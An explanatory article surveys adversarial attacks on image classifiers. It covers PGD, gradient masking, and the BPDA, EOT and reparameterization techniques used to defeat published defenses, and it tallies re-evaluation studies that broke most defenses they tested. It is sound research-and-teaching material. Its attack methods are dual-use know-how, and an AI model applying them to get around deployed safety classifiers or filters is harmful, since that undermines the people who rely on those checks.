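# How often explanations of model robustness survive adaptive attacks

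## What is an explanation of robustness, and what would refute it?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "dog" or "truck". In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to make these classifiers fail, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, which are changes to a model or its training intended to make it robust.

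A paper that proposes a defense usually also explains why it should work, for instance because random noise drowns out the attacker's changes or because the architecture ignores them. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may also rest on an explanation of why the system behaves well. Testing the defense is not enough to test its explanation, because a defense can work even if the explanation is wrong, or fail even if part of the explanation is true.

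### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They moved the values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, labeled the photograph a panda before the change and a gibbon after it (*Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey), though a person sees the same panda in both pictures.

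A computer stores a color picture as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Each value has 256 possible levels, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1, so adjacent levels are 1/255 apart. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a common rule lets the attacker change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. A red value of 0.500 can therefore become anything from 0.469 to 0.531. Each change is small, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture at once.

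Small changes to an input's values can add up to a large change in a model's output when there are many values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy considered a simple model that multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With ε at 8/255, an average weight of 0.1 (a made-up figure) and 3,072 values, the sum rises by about 9.6, although no single value has changed visibly. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave in roughly this linear way.

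Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend counting it image by image, so that an image counts as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 images and a second attack succeeds on a different 30. Robust accuracy would appear to be 70% if measured with either attack alone, but the correct figure is 40%, and a third attack might lower it further.

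### Threat models and the standard attack

None of these figures means anything without a threat model, the stated limits on what the attacker knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under a typical threat model for CIFAR-10, any wrong label counts as success, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and the attacker knows everything about the model. Without the limit on changes, the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Researchers may learn something useful from an attack that needs a change of 16/255, but it does not refute a claim about 8/255.

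An attacker with white-box access knows the model's design and weights, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Defense research mostly assumes white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a design should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret that is easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for every input, but the method itself has to be public.

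The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It works on the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each value in the picture, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Proj then pulls back any value that is more than 8/255 from the original or outside the range from 0 to 1. With α at 2/255, a value that starts at 0.500 and is always pushed upward reaches 0.531 after four steps and stays there. The attack starts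 from a random point within the limit, and careful evaluators run it from many such points. The older fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda example, takes a single full-sized step from the original picture.

### Three statements in one

A hypothetical paper puts a blur filter in front of a classifier, runs PGD, and reports 60% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for the classifier alone. It claims that the filter removes the attacker's changes before they reach the classifier. Papers of this kind tend to conflate three statements.

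"The attacks we tried failed" describes what happened on those 60% of images. To support it, a paper needs only to list the attacks and their settings and release the code and trained model, so that others can repeat the runs. The statement doesn't explain why the attacks failed. There may have been a bug, or the attacks may have run for too few steps. Carlini and colleagues note that, at a limit of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite work in which a million were needed.

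To claim that a model is robust is to claim that no attack within the threat model succeeds, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues define robustness by the largest loss that any allowed change to the input can produce, whereas PGD gives only the largest loss it happened to find. To argue that the gap is small, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. This is good empirical evidence, but they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might still exist, and only a proof would rule those out.

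An explanation of the form "It is robust because of X" claims a cause as well as robustness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* surveys a family of theories on which changing a cause in the right way also changes its effect. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the needle is not the cause. The change also has to be "surgical", meaning that it acts on the effect only through the supposed cause. Giving patients a pill to test the drug in it may not meet this condition, because patients can improve from expecting the pill to help even if the drug does nothing.

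The same problem arises in defense papers. In the blur paper, robust accuracy under PGD falls from 60% to zero when the filter is removed. The filter may have protected the model. Or it may only have spoiled the gradients that PGD follows, which is called gradient masking, in which case removing the filter repaired the attack and the model was never robust. Both explanations fit the results. Such an experiment supports an explanation only if the attack is about as good at finding the adversarial examples that exist with the filter as without it.

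Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early experiment with a better control. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier on adversarial examples, and its error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. To check whether altering the training images in any way would have helped, they trained further networks on random alterations of the same maximum size, and the error rates were still 86.2% and 90.4%. The choice of alteration therefore mattered, but the comparison explains only resistance to a single one-step attack, which Carlini and colleagues consider far too weak to establish robustness.

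An explanation also has to be specific enough to be refuted. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that papers often present speculation as explanation, including some of their own. Their main example is batch normalization, a popular technique that speeds up training. Its inventors credited it with reducing "internal covariate shift", a drift in the signals inside the network, but never specified how to measure the drift. Others then repeated the explanation as fact. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize papers that introduce several changes at once and never remove them one by one to find out which ones improved the results.

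Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of "mechanistic" in this field. They range from a strict one that requires a causal claim about a network's internal workings to a label for all research on interpreting AI models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter still and requires falsifiable explanations of the process from start to finish. For defenses, a simpler definition is enough. A mechanistic explanation identifies a part or property of the system, such as a filter or a training method, that affects robustness when someone changes it.

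### Adaptive attacks and the asymmetry of evidence

Adaptive attacks provide the strongest evidence for or against a robustness claim. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how the defense works and limited only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the defense, the attacker can adapt the attack again. An attack is therefore adaptive only relative to a particular defense, so one designed for a noise layer is not adaptive when used unchanged against a blur filter. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that papers commonly reuse old "adaptive" attacks without changing them to fit the new defense.

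An attacker needs only one method that works, as Athalye and colleagues point out, while a defender must show that none can. An attack refutes a numerical accuracy claim by pushing accuracy below the claimed figure. If a paper claims 60% accuracy on 10,000 test images, an attack that causes errors on 4,001 of them refutes the claim, even if every earlier attack failed.

A failed attack is still some evidence of robustness, and it is stronger evidence the more likely the attack was to succeed if a weakness existed. Random trials provide almost none. Carlini and his co-authors give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching. A skilled attacker who studies the design and spends weeks on it provides a much better test, though nobody can say exactly how much better.

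Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can refute "Everything with X is secure", since one break of one system with X is enough, but cannot refute "Nothing without X is secure". Refuting the second claim would require finding a system that lacks X and is secure, and no observation shows that a system is secure. Authors easily move from the first claim to the second. If a model with a filter survives some attacks, that is a little evidence that the filter is sufficient for robustness, but no evidence that it is necessary.

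Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the model's answer. It settles the robustness claim for the images it covers, but as Carlini and colleagues caution, those are usually only the particular images that someone has checked. All such proofs also rest on assumptions about what the attacker can do. A certificate doesn't identify the cause of the robustness unless the proof itself relies on the property that the authors credit.

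### Four ways it can turn out

The blur paper's robustness claim and its explanation can each be right or wrong, so a capable attacker's study of the paper has four possible outcomes.

- The model is robust for the stated reason. Attacks built specifically for the filtered model still leave 60% of the images correctly classified. Measurements show that the filter removes nearly all of the attacker's changes, and without it the model falls to zero.
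- The model is robust for another reason. The 60% holds, but it also holds when researchers take the filter out. The authors had trained their classifier on adversarial examples as well, and the training did all the work.
- The model is not robust, although the mechanism is real. The filter does erase the fine-grained speckle that ordinary attacks produce. An attacker who knows about it makes broad, smooth changes instead, which pass through a blur almost untouched, and accuracy drops to zero.
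- The model is not robust and the mechanism is absent. The blur is so faint that the speckle passes through nearly intact. PGD failed only because the filter's code rounds its output, which leaves the attack with gradients of zero. An attacker who skips the rounding when computing gradients brings accuracy to zero.

Actual results are often mixed. An attack may reduce a defense's claimed 60% to 20%, which makes the claim false but leaves the remaining 20% to be explained. Batch normalization seems to be a similar case, outside security, to a defense that is robust for a different reason than the one given. The technique works, but Lipton and Steinhardt cite research suggesting that the original explanation may be wrong. Finding that out required an experiment on the supposed cause, because no attack could have revealed it.

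The two failures are harder to tell apart, because the attacker reports zero accuracy in both. "Robust because of the filter" is false either way, since there is no robustness left to explain. But the narrower claim that the filter erases the attacker's changes is true of the speckle in one case and false in the other. A filter that partly works might be worth combining with another defense, unlike one that does nothing.

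To test whether a filter removes adversarial perturbations, researchers could take the ones that worked against the bare classifier, pass them through the filter, and measure how much remains. If little remains, the mechanism was real and the attacker went around it. If most remains, the filter never removed much. Attackers have little reason to run this check, because they are usually testing the claim of robustness rather than the explanation for it. Tramèr and colleagues say their main goal was to assess whether each defense's original evaluation was appropriate, and they explicitly decline to conclude that the techniques behind the defenses have no merit.

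## How can a model resist attacks without being robust?

A model can withstand PGD because few adversarial examples exist within the attacker's limit, or because PGD fails to find the ones that do. Gradient masking is the second case. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails when the gradient is too small, too noisy or points the wrong way. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, uses the term for any defense that works by making the gradient useless in one of these ways.

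Masking takes some effort to overcome, but Athalye and colleagues don't count that as security. If an attack on one model takes a second and an equally successful attack on another takes ten, they regard the two models as equally robust.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier takes a single number x between 0 and 1 and computes the score s(x) = floor(10x)/10, which is x rounded down to one decimal place. It answers "dog" if the score is below 0.5 and "truck" otherwise. The input is 0.46, which scores 0.4, so the classifier correctly answers "dog". The attacker may change x by at most 0.06, to anything from 0.40 to 0.52.

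The graph of this score is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps. At 0.46 the slope is zero, so PGD computes its next position as 0.46 + α·0 = 0.46 and stays there no matter how many steps it takes. An evaluator who relies on PGD will record the input as safe, even though 0.52 is within the limit and scores 0.5, which makes the answer "truck".

An attacker who knows the design can see that the staircase is never more than 0.1 from the line s = x, which has a slope of 1. So the attacker computes the score with the real staircase but uses 1 wherever PGD needs the staircase's slope. With steps of 0.03, x moves from 0.46 to 0.49 and then to 0.52, where the class flips. The classifier was just as vulnerable during the first attack, which failed to reveal it.

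Cruder methods also work here. A point picked at random between 0.40 and 0.52 has a one in six chance of being at 0.50 or above. An attacker who can see only scores could compare the scores at 0.41 and 0.51, which are 0.4 and 0.5, and calculate a slope of 1.

Goodfellow uses a similar staircase to criticize CLEVER, a score that samples gradients around an input to estimate how large a perturbation an attacker would need. His staircase has 255 steps, so inserting it into an image classifier only reduces the classifier's precision to 8 bits. The sampled gradients would then be zero at practically every point, and CLEVER would rate a defenseless network as highly robust. Replacing the jumps with very short, steep ramps makes the function continuous but hardly helps, because random samples almost never land on a ramp.

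Engineers also use step functions like these for reasons other than defense. Quantization, for example, rounds a network's numbers to low precision so that it can run on small devices. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), the vanishing gradients make quantized models look resistant, but attackers can create adversarial examples on a full-precision copy and use them on the quantized model, often with more success than against unquantized models.

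### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design, whether or not its designers intended it. They found it in seven of the nine defenses they examined and distinguished three kinds.

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect. They usually come from an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression, but numerical errors can also cause them. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that were so confident, with outputs of exactly 1 and 0, that limited numerical precision turned their gradients into zeros. The classifiers had no added defense, and a modified loss function solved the problem.

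The remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, which is what the attacker did to the staircase. Many defenses put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). The preprocessor is supposed to clean the picture without changing it much, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

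In practice the attacker runs the picture x̂ through the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original picture. The general version works for a troublesome layer anywhere in a network. The attacker approximates the layer with a smooth function and uses that function only on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The forward pass, which produces the model's answer, keeps the real layer. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defense and ineffective against another. Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

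### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses randomly change the input or the network on each run, so the gradient an attacker computes on one run is for a different version of the model from the one used on the next.

Suppose that raising a pixel's value increases the loss by 1 on average, but the slope in any single run is either +6 or −4, with equal probability. An attacker who relies on the slope from one run moves the pixel the wrong way half the time. The average slope over 100 runs has the right sign about 97% of the time.

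Expectation over transformation, or EOT, is this averaging. If the defense applies a random transformation t, drawn from a distribution T, the attacker optimizes the expected output, whose gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here E is the average over T, and t₁ to tₖ are k fresh draws. The attacker needs to know the distribution but not which draw the defender will use. Athalye and colleagues found that k = 10 was enough against a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. They also had to fix a numerical instability, after which accuracy fell to 0% at the standard limit of 0.031 (8/255).

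Another defense resized each picture at random and padded it with zeros at a random position, giving about 12,500 possible patterns. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a new sample of patterns at each step. It reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model got the picture wrong in all ten runs.

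### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Defenses that run a network many times in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input, tend to have vanishing or exploding gradients, which PGD can't use. The gradient of the whole loop is the product of the slopes of its steps. If each of 100 steps has a slope of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻³⁰, and if each has a slope of 1.5, it is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

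Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The defense searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to the input, then classifies G(z) instead of the input. This should remove whatever the attacker added, assuming the generator can't produce adversarial pictures.

Reparameterization avoids differentiating through the loop. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), choosing a differentiable function h whose outputs the defense leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The system then computes f(h(z)), which has an ordinary gradient with respect to z. For Defense-GAN, h can be the generator itself, since a perfect search would return any picture the generator had made. The attacker looks for the z that minimizes

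‖G(z) − x‖² + c·ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the new picture close to the original. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier moves toward a wrong answer, and c sets its weight. On handwritten digits, this attack always found an adversarial picture that the generator can produce. The average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the classifier without the defense.

These pictures did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect and shifts even pictures that came from the generator. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, treating the whole search as if it changed nothing, and succeeded on only 45% of inputs. BPDA did better against PixelDefend, a similar defense with vanishing gradients, where it cut accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Reparameterization is the direct remedy for vanishing and exploding gradients, but BPDA can sometimes replace it.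 Defeating a defense may also take two techniques at once. The strongest of a set of picture-cleaning methods were both random and non-differentiable, and combining EOT with BPDA defeated them.

The problem persists in newer defenses that clean images with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The literature survey *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work showing that attackers' software computed incorrect gradients through these steps, and that a tool called DiffBreak now computes them correctly.

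### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave in a roughly linear way. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow coauthored, based a defense on that argument.

The defense replaces each pixel value with a row of digits that fills with 1s as the value rises, like a thermometer. With l levels, digit k is 1 if the value is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise, so a value of 0.66 with ten levels becomes 1111110000. An ordinary first layer multiplies the pixel value by one weight, so its response is proportional to the value. With ten digits, the layer has ten weights per pixel, so its response can rise steeply in one range of values and fall in another. The encoding was meant to break the linearity that attacks exploit.

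Buckman and colleagues reported that their method reached 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack, compared with a previous best of 50.00%. They also presented evidence that the encoding helps networks find "more-non-linear decision boundaries".

PGD can't adjust digits that are either 0 or 1, so the designers built their own attack for the encoded inputs, called LS-PGA. Thermometer encoding alone kept about 50% accuracy against this attack at a limit of 0.031. Combining the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, raised accuracy to about 80%. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists this evaluation as flawed because the attack took only seven steps.

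Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense with BPDA. The forward pass used the real digits, while on the backward pass each digit became a ramp:

τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

The ramp is zero up to the digit's threshold and then rises with a slope of 1, and rounding it up recovers the digit. For a value of 0.66, the six digits that are already 1 have a usable slope. These slopes were enough to reduce the accuracy of thermometer encoding alone from 50% to 0%. At half the usual limit, accuracy was already down to 1%, which is no measurable improvement over an undefended network.

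With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training on examples from LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

The original paper contained evidence that the thermometer model was less robust than its 80% accuracy under white-box attack suggested. Under a black-box transfer attack, which used adversarial examples created on an ordinary adversarially trained network, the model's accuracy was 67%. A white-box attacker could use those same examples, so the model's true white-box accuracy could not have been higher than 67%.

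The stated explanation made the 80% look more plausible than it was. A gradient attack treats the loss as linear at each step, so making a network less linear can make the attack fail, whether or not the network becomes any safer. LS-PGA's failure could therefore have meant that the network was robust or only that the attack didn't work on it. The transfer attack was a better test because it didn't need the thermometer model's gradients. Athalye and colleagues did not measure how linear the network was. Its decision boundaries may well have been less linear, as Buckman and colleagues reported, without this protecting it.

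### Masking that a model learns

Training can also produce masking in a network with no rounding, randomness or loops. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr et al., 2018) found that when networks are trained on adversarial examples from fast one-step attacks, the loss develops small, sharp curves around the training images that mislead those attacks. The network does well in training because the attack has become weak, but stronger perturbations still succeed.

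*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes a network trained with the fast gradient sign method at 16/255. The network had 71% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 77% on pictures that the same method had altered by up to 8/255, so the attack made the pictures easier to classify. Another attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), reduced accuracy to 0%.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable models with no components like JPEG compression, so checking a model's design for suspicious components is not enough to rule out masking.

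### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviors that suggest masking. In each case, an attack does worse than it would if it were working properly.

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack has many chances to correct its course, so if a single step does better, the longer attack has probably become stuck at a point where every small move looks like a step backward.
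- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker, so the gradients must be leading the white-box attack astray. Thermometer encoding showed this sign.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail. With no limit, a successful change always exists. The designers of Defense-GAN ran an attack of this kind that fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%.
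- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. If blind guessing works better than following the gradient, the gradient is useless.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate. A larger limit allows everything that a smaller one does, and more. In Gomes's example, doubling the limit to 16/255 raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 77% to 88.5%.

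The staircase classifier shows four of the five signs. PGD stays at 0.46 however far it is allowed to move, so it fails both with a larger limit and with no limit. Random sampling succeeds one time in six, and an attack transferred from the straight line s = x succeeds every time. The first sign is missing because one-step and iterative attacks both fail completely.

Researchers still use these checks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran the second on kernel machines, an older family of classifiers. It compared PGD with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs at nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one model, and the paper concluded that only that model masked its gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a variation on random sampling to examine a defense that compresses images. Replacing the gradient of the compression step with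 random noise gave about the same results, which suggests that the real gradient had contributed nothing.

### Why passing all five is not enough

A warning sign is a contradiction between two results, and a single sign is enough to show that an attack was not working properly. If no sign appears, the attacks' results are consistent with one another, but the attacks may all share a flaw. Athalye and colleagues caution that the five signs may not capture every case of masking.

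Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found four defenses that pass all five tests but are much less robust than PGD suggests. Many attacks try to raise the margin z_max − z_y above zero, where z_y is the model's score for the correct class and z_max is its highest score for any other class. An attack can do this by raising z_max or lowering z_y, and the gradient combines the two directions. If the part that lowers z_y is much larger than the part that raises z_max, the attack mostly lowers z_y, even if only raising z_max would lead to an adversarial example.

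Their own one-dimensional example has an input at 0, which the attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving toward +2 quickly lowers the correct class's score, but the classifier is still right at +2. Moving toward −2 raises the wrong class's score more slowly, but the classifier is wrong at −2. PGD follows the steeper change toward +2 and fails. Unlike in the staircase example, the slope is neither zero nor random, and the attack moves steadily in the wrong direction.

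Ma and colleagues' attack pursues the two parts separately before combining them. Against one of the four defenses, adversarial interpolation training, PGD left 73% accuracy at 8/255 and the new attack left 45%. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduced it to 36%. Yet the defense had shown none of the warning signs:

| Attack on adversarial interpolation training | Success rate |
|---|---|
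| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 23% |
| PGD | 28% |
| PGD with no effective limit | 100% |
| Transferred from an undefended network | 11% |
| SPSA | 25% |
| Random sampling, where PGD had failed | 0% |

SPSA did not reveal the problem because it estimates the slope of the same kind of loss, so the imbalance affects it too. When Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with their two-part loss instead, its success rate rose from 25% to 40%.

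They traced part of the problem to label smoothing, a common training technique that encourages a network to spread its confidence evenly over the wrong classes. An ordinary network has 0% accuracy under PGD. Label smoothing raised this to 11%, but accuracy under the new attack was still 0%. Someone testing label smoothing with PGD alone would have concluded that it provides some robustness.

The result of a check can also depend on who runs it. Ma and colleagues had recorded complete success with an unlimited PGD attack on the same adversarial interpolation defense. Gomes ran his own unlimited PGD attack and found that 4% accuracy remained, which he took as one sign of masking.

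A more recent defense, "ensemble everything everywhere", combines noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of the network. It seemed to have especially good evidence against masking, because attacks with no limit on perturbation size worked so well that they could turn a blank image into something with cat-like features when aimed at the label "cat". Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, nevertheless found severe masking within the usual limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left 62% accuracy and PGD with 500 steps left 54%. They then replaced the unusual rule for combining the layers' predictions with a simple average, attacked that version and transferred the results, which lowered accuracy to 33%. EOT lowered it to 28%, and more steps and a different loss function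 lowered it to 11%. These figures correct for a bug in their first attack, found by Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, that had allowed perturbations larger than the limit.

Researchers still treat the absence of a sign of gradient masking as evidence that the gradients are sound. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues against masking partly on the grounds that white-box attacks had a strong effect while transferred ones had almost none. Informative gradients would produce this pattern, but transferred examples may also fail because the two models are too different, which is why Carlini and colleagues recommend making them on a model as similar to the target as possible. The study left black-box attacks that query the detector and a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

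## How often have published defenses been broken?

In four studies published between 2017 and 2022, researchers re-tested 41 defenses for image classifiers and judged 39 of them broken. That total depends on how the researchers chose the defenses and what they counted as a break, and both differed from study to study.

### Four re-evaluations

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, which try to recognize and reject adversarial examples, from the first seven papers on the subject. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Two caught about 98% of the adversarial examples in this test on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together, and succeeded every time against these two detectors. The detectors hardly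 made the attacker's job harder, since the average distance between an adversarial digit and the original (the square root of the summed squared changes) was 2.05 without a detector and 2.26 or 2.31 with one.

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They broke only the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, six completely and one (Defense-GAN) partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not invalidate its designers' claims. The other kept 15% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation limit.

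According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses to see whether claims of robustness had become more reliable, and broke all of them. The designers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply to the first message.

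Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defenses that run an optimization on each input as it arrives, either to clean the image or to adjust the model. Most of the defenses came from conference papers, but two came from preprints and one from a workshop paper. All nine papers had overstated their defense's robust accuracy.

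| Study | How it chose its sample | What counted as a break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection | Fooling classifier and detector together, with little extra distortion | 10 of 10 evaded: 5 added no robustness, 3 added a little, 2 helped only on simple pictures |
| Athalye and colleagues | All nine ICLR 2018 defenses claiming white-box robustness without a proof | Getting around the defense within the paper's own threat model | 7 of 9: 6 completely, 1 partly |
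| Tramèr and colleagues | Thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, at most one per idea | A substantial drop from the claimed accuracy | 13 of 13 |
| Croce and colleagues | Nine recent test-time defenses of varied design | Accuracy below the reported figure | 9 of 9 overstated, and 4 made the underlying model weaker |

Totals for the whole field are rougher. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) says he has broken over thirty published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. The two totals must overlap heavily, since he coauthored three of the four studies in the table. Neither is complete. For example, *AutoAdvExBench* cites three of those studies and two breaks of single defenses,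 but leaves out the seven ICLR defenses.

### What counts as a break

Tramèr and colleagues aimed only to show that a better attack could reduce accuracy below what each paper had reported. Most of their attacks went much further and brought the defended model down to the level of a baseline model. One defense, which combined several classifiers using an error-correcting code, fell from a claimed accuracy of 57% to under 5%.

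The test-time defenses had more varied results. Their accuracy fell by anything from 4.7 to 52.5 percentage points, so the number of breaks depends on where one draws the line. Croce and colleagues' figures support at least five different counts:

| Definition of a break | Defenses that meet it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is below the reported figure | 9 of 9 |
| Accuracy is at least 10 points below the reported figure | 5 of 9 |
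| Accuracy is less than half the reported figure | 4 of 9 |
| The same model does at least as well without the defense | 5 of 9 |
| Accuracy is below 1% | 0 of 9 |

The "less than half" group includes a defense that cleans pictures with a generative model. Its designers reported 69.7% accuracy under attack, but Croce and colleagues measured 33.7%. The paper's claim was therefore wrong, but calling the method broken is a little unfair, because the classifier alone has 0% accuracy under attack. The defense does give some protection, though it requires 176 times as much computation.

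Similarly, the seven failures in the ICLR tally include a method for detecting adversarial examples, though its designers had not proposed it as a defense as such.

### Why the counts are not a failure rate

The studies can't establish that nearly all defenses fail, even with a count of 13 out of 13, mainly because the defenses weren't chosen at random.

Attackers choose their targets, and a paper's own results often show which defenses are weak. The defense that Carlini attacked in 2024 had appeared at one of the top computer security conferences. Its designers claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy on the ten digits. The claim could therefore be ruled out without running an attack. Carlini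 broke the defense by changing one line of the evaluation code, then broke two revised versions just as easily. He notes that defenses whose evaluations show serious flaws are usually easy to break. An attacker who looks for such flaws will therefore succeed most of the time, however robust other defenses are.

Tramèr and colleagues gave a reason for choosing each defense, and by those reasons some sound like easy targets and others like strong ones. They picked one defense because it rested on what they considered a common misconception, and another because it masked gradients on purpose and would have contradicted the accepted view if it had worked. They picked a third because it strengthened an earlier defense and they expected it to be a strong candidate. They described the ensemble defenses they chose, which combine several models, as apparently the strongest of that type.

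When two defenses used the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they kept only one. This makes sense for a tutorial on attacks, but it means the result counts ideas rather than papers. Dozens of published defenses are small variations on adversarial training, which has held up comparatively well. A sample that included all of them would have a lower failure rate, unless the failed ideas had just as many variations.

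Leaving out certified defenses also raises the break rate. Athalye and colleagues excluded two ICLR papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Counting all three as unbroken would lower the rate from 7 of 9 (78%) to 7 of 12 (58%).

Publication also affects which results appear. Carlini, Rando and colleagues observe that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defense worth publishing, so attack papers tend to present a failure that affects many defenses at once. A team that attacked nine defenses and broke two would have a harder time getting published. Tramèr and colleagues partly address this concern by stating that their paper covers every defense they initially selected and that they did not choose which evaluations to present based on the results. That rules out dropping failed attacks from the initial list, but it doesn't make the list representative.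 They may also have added to the list later, since they say they chose the error-correcting code because another ensemble defense had turned out not to be robust.

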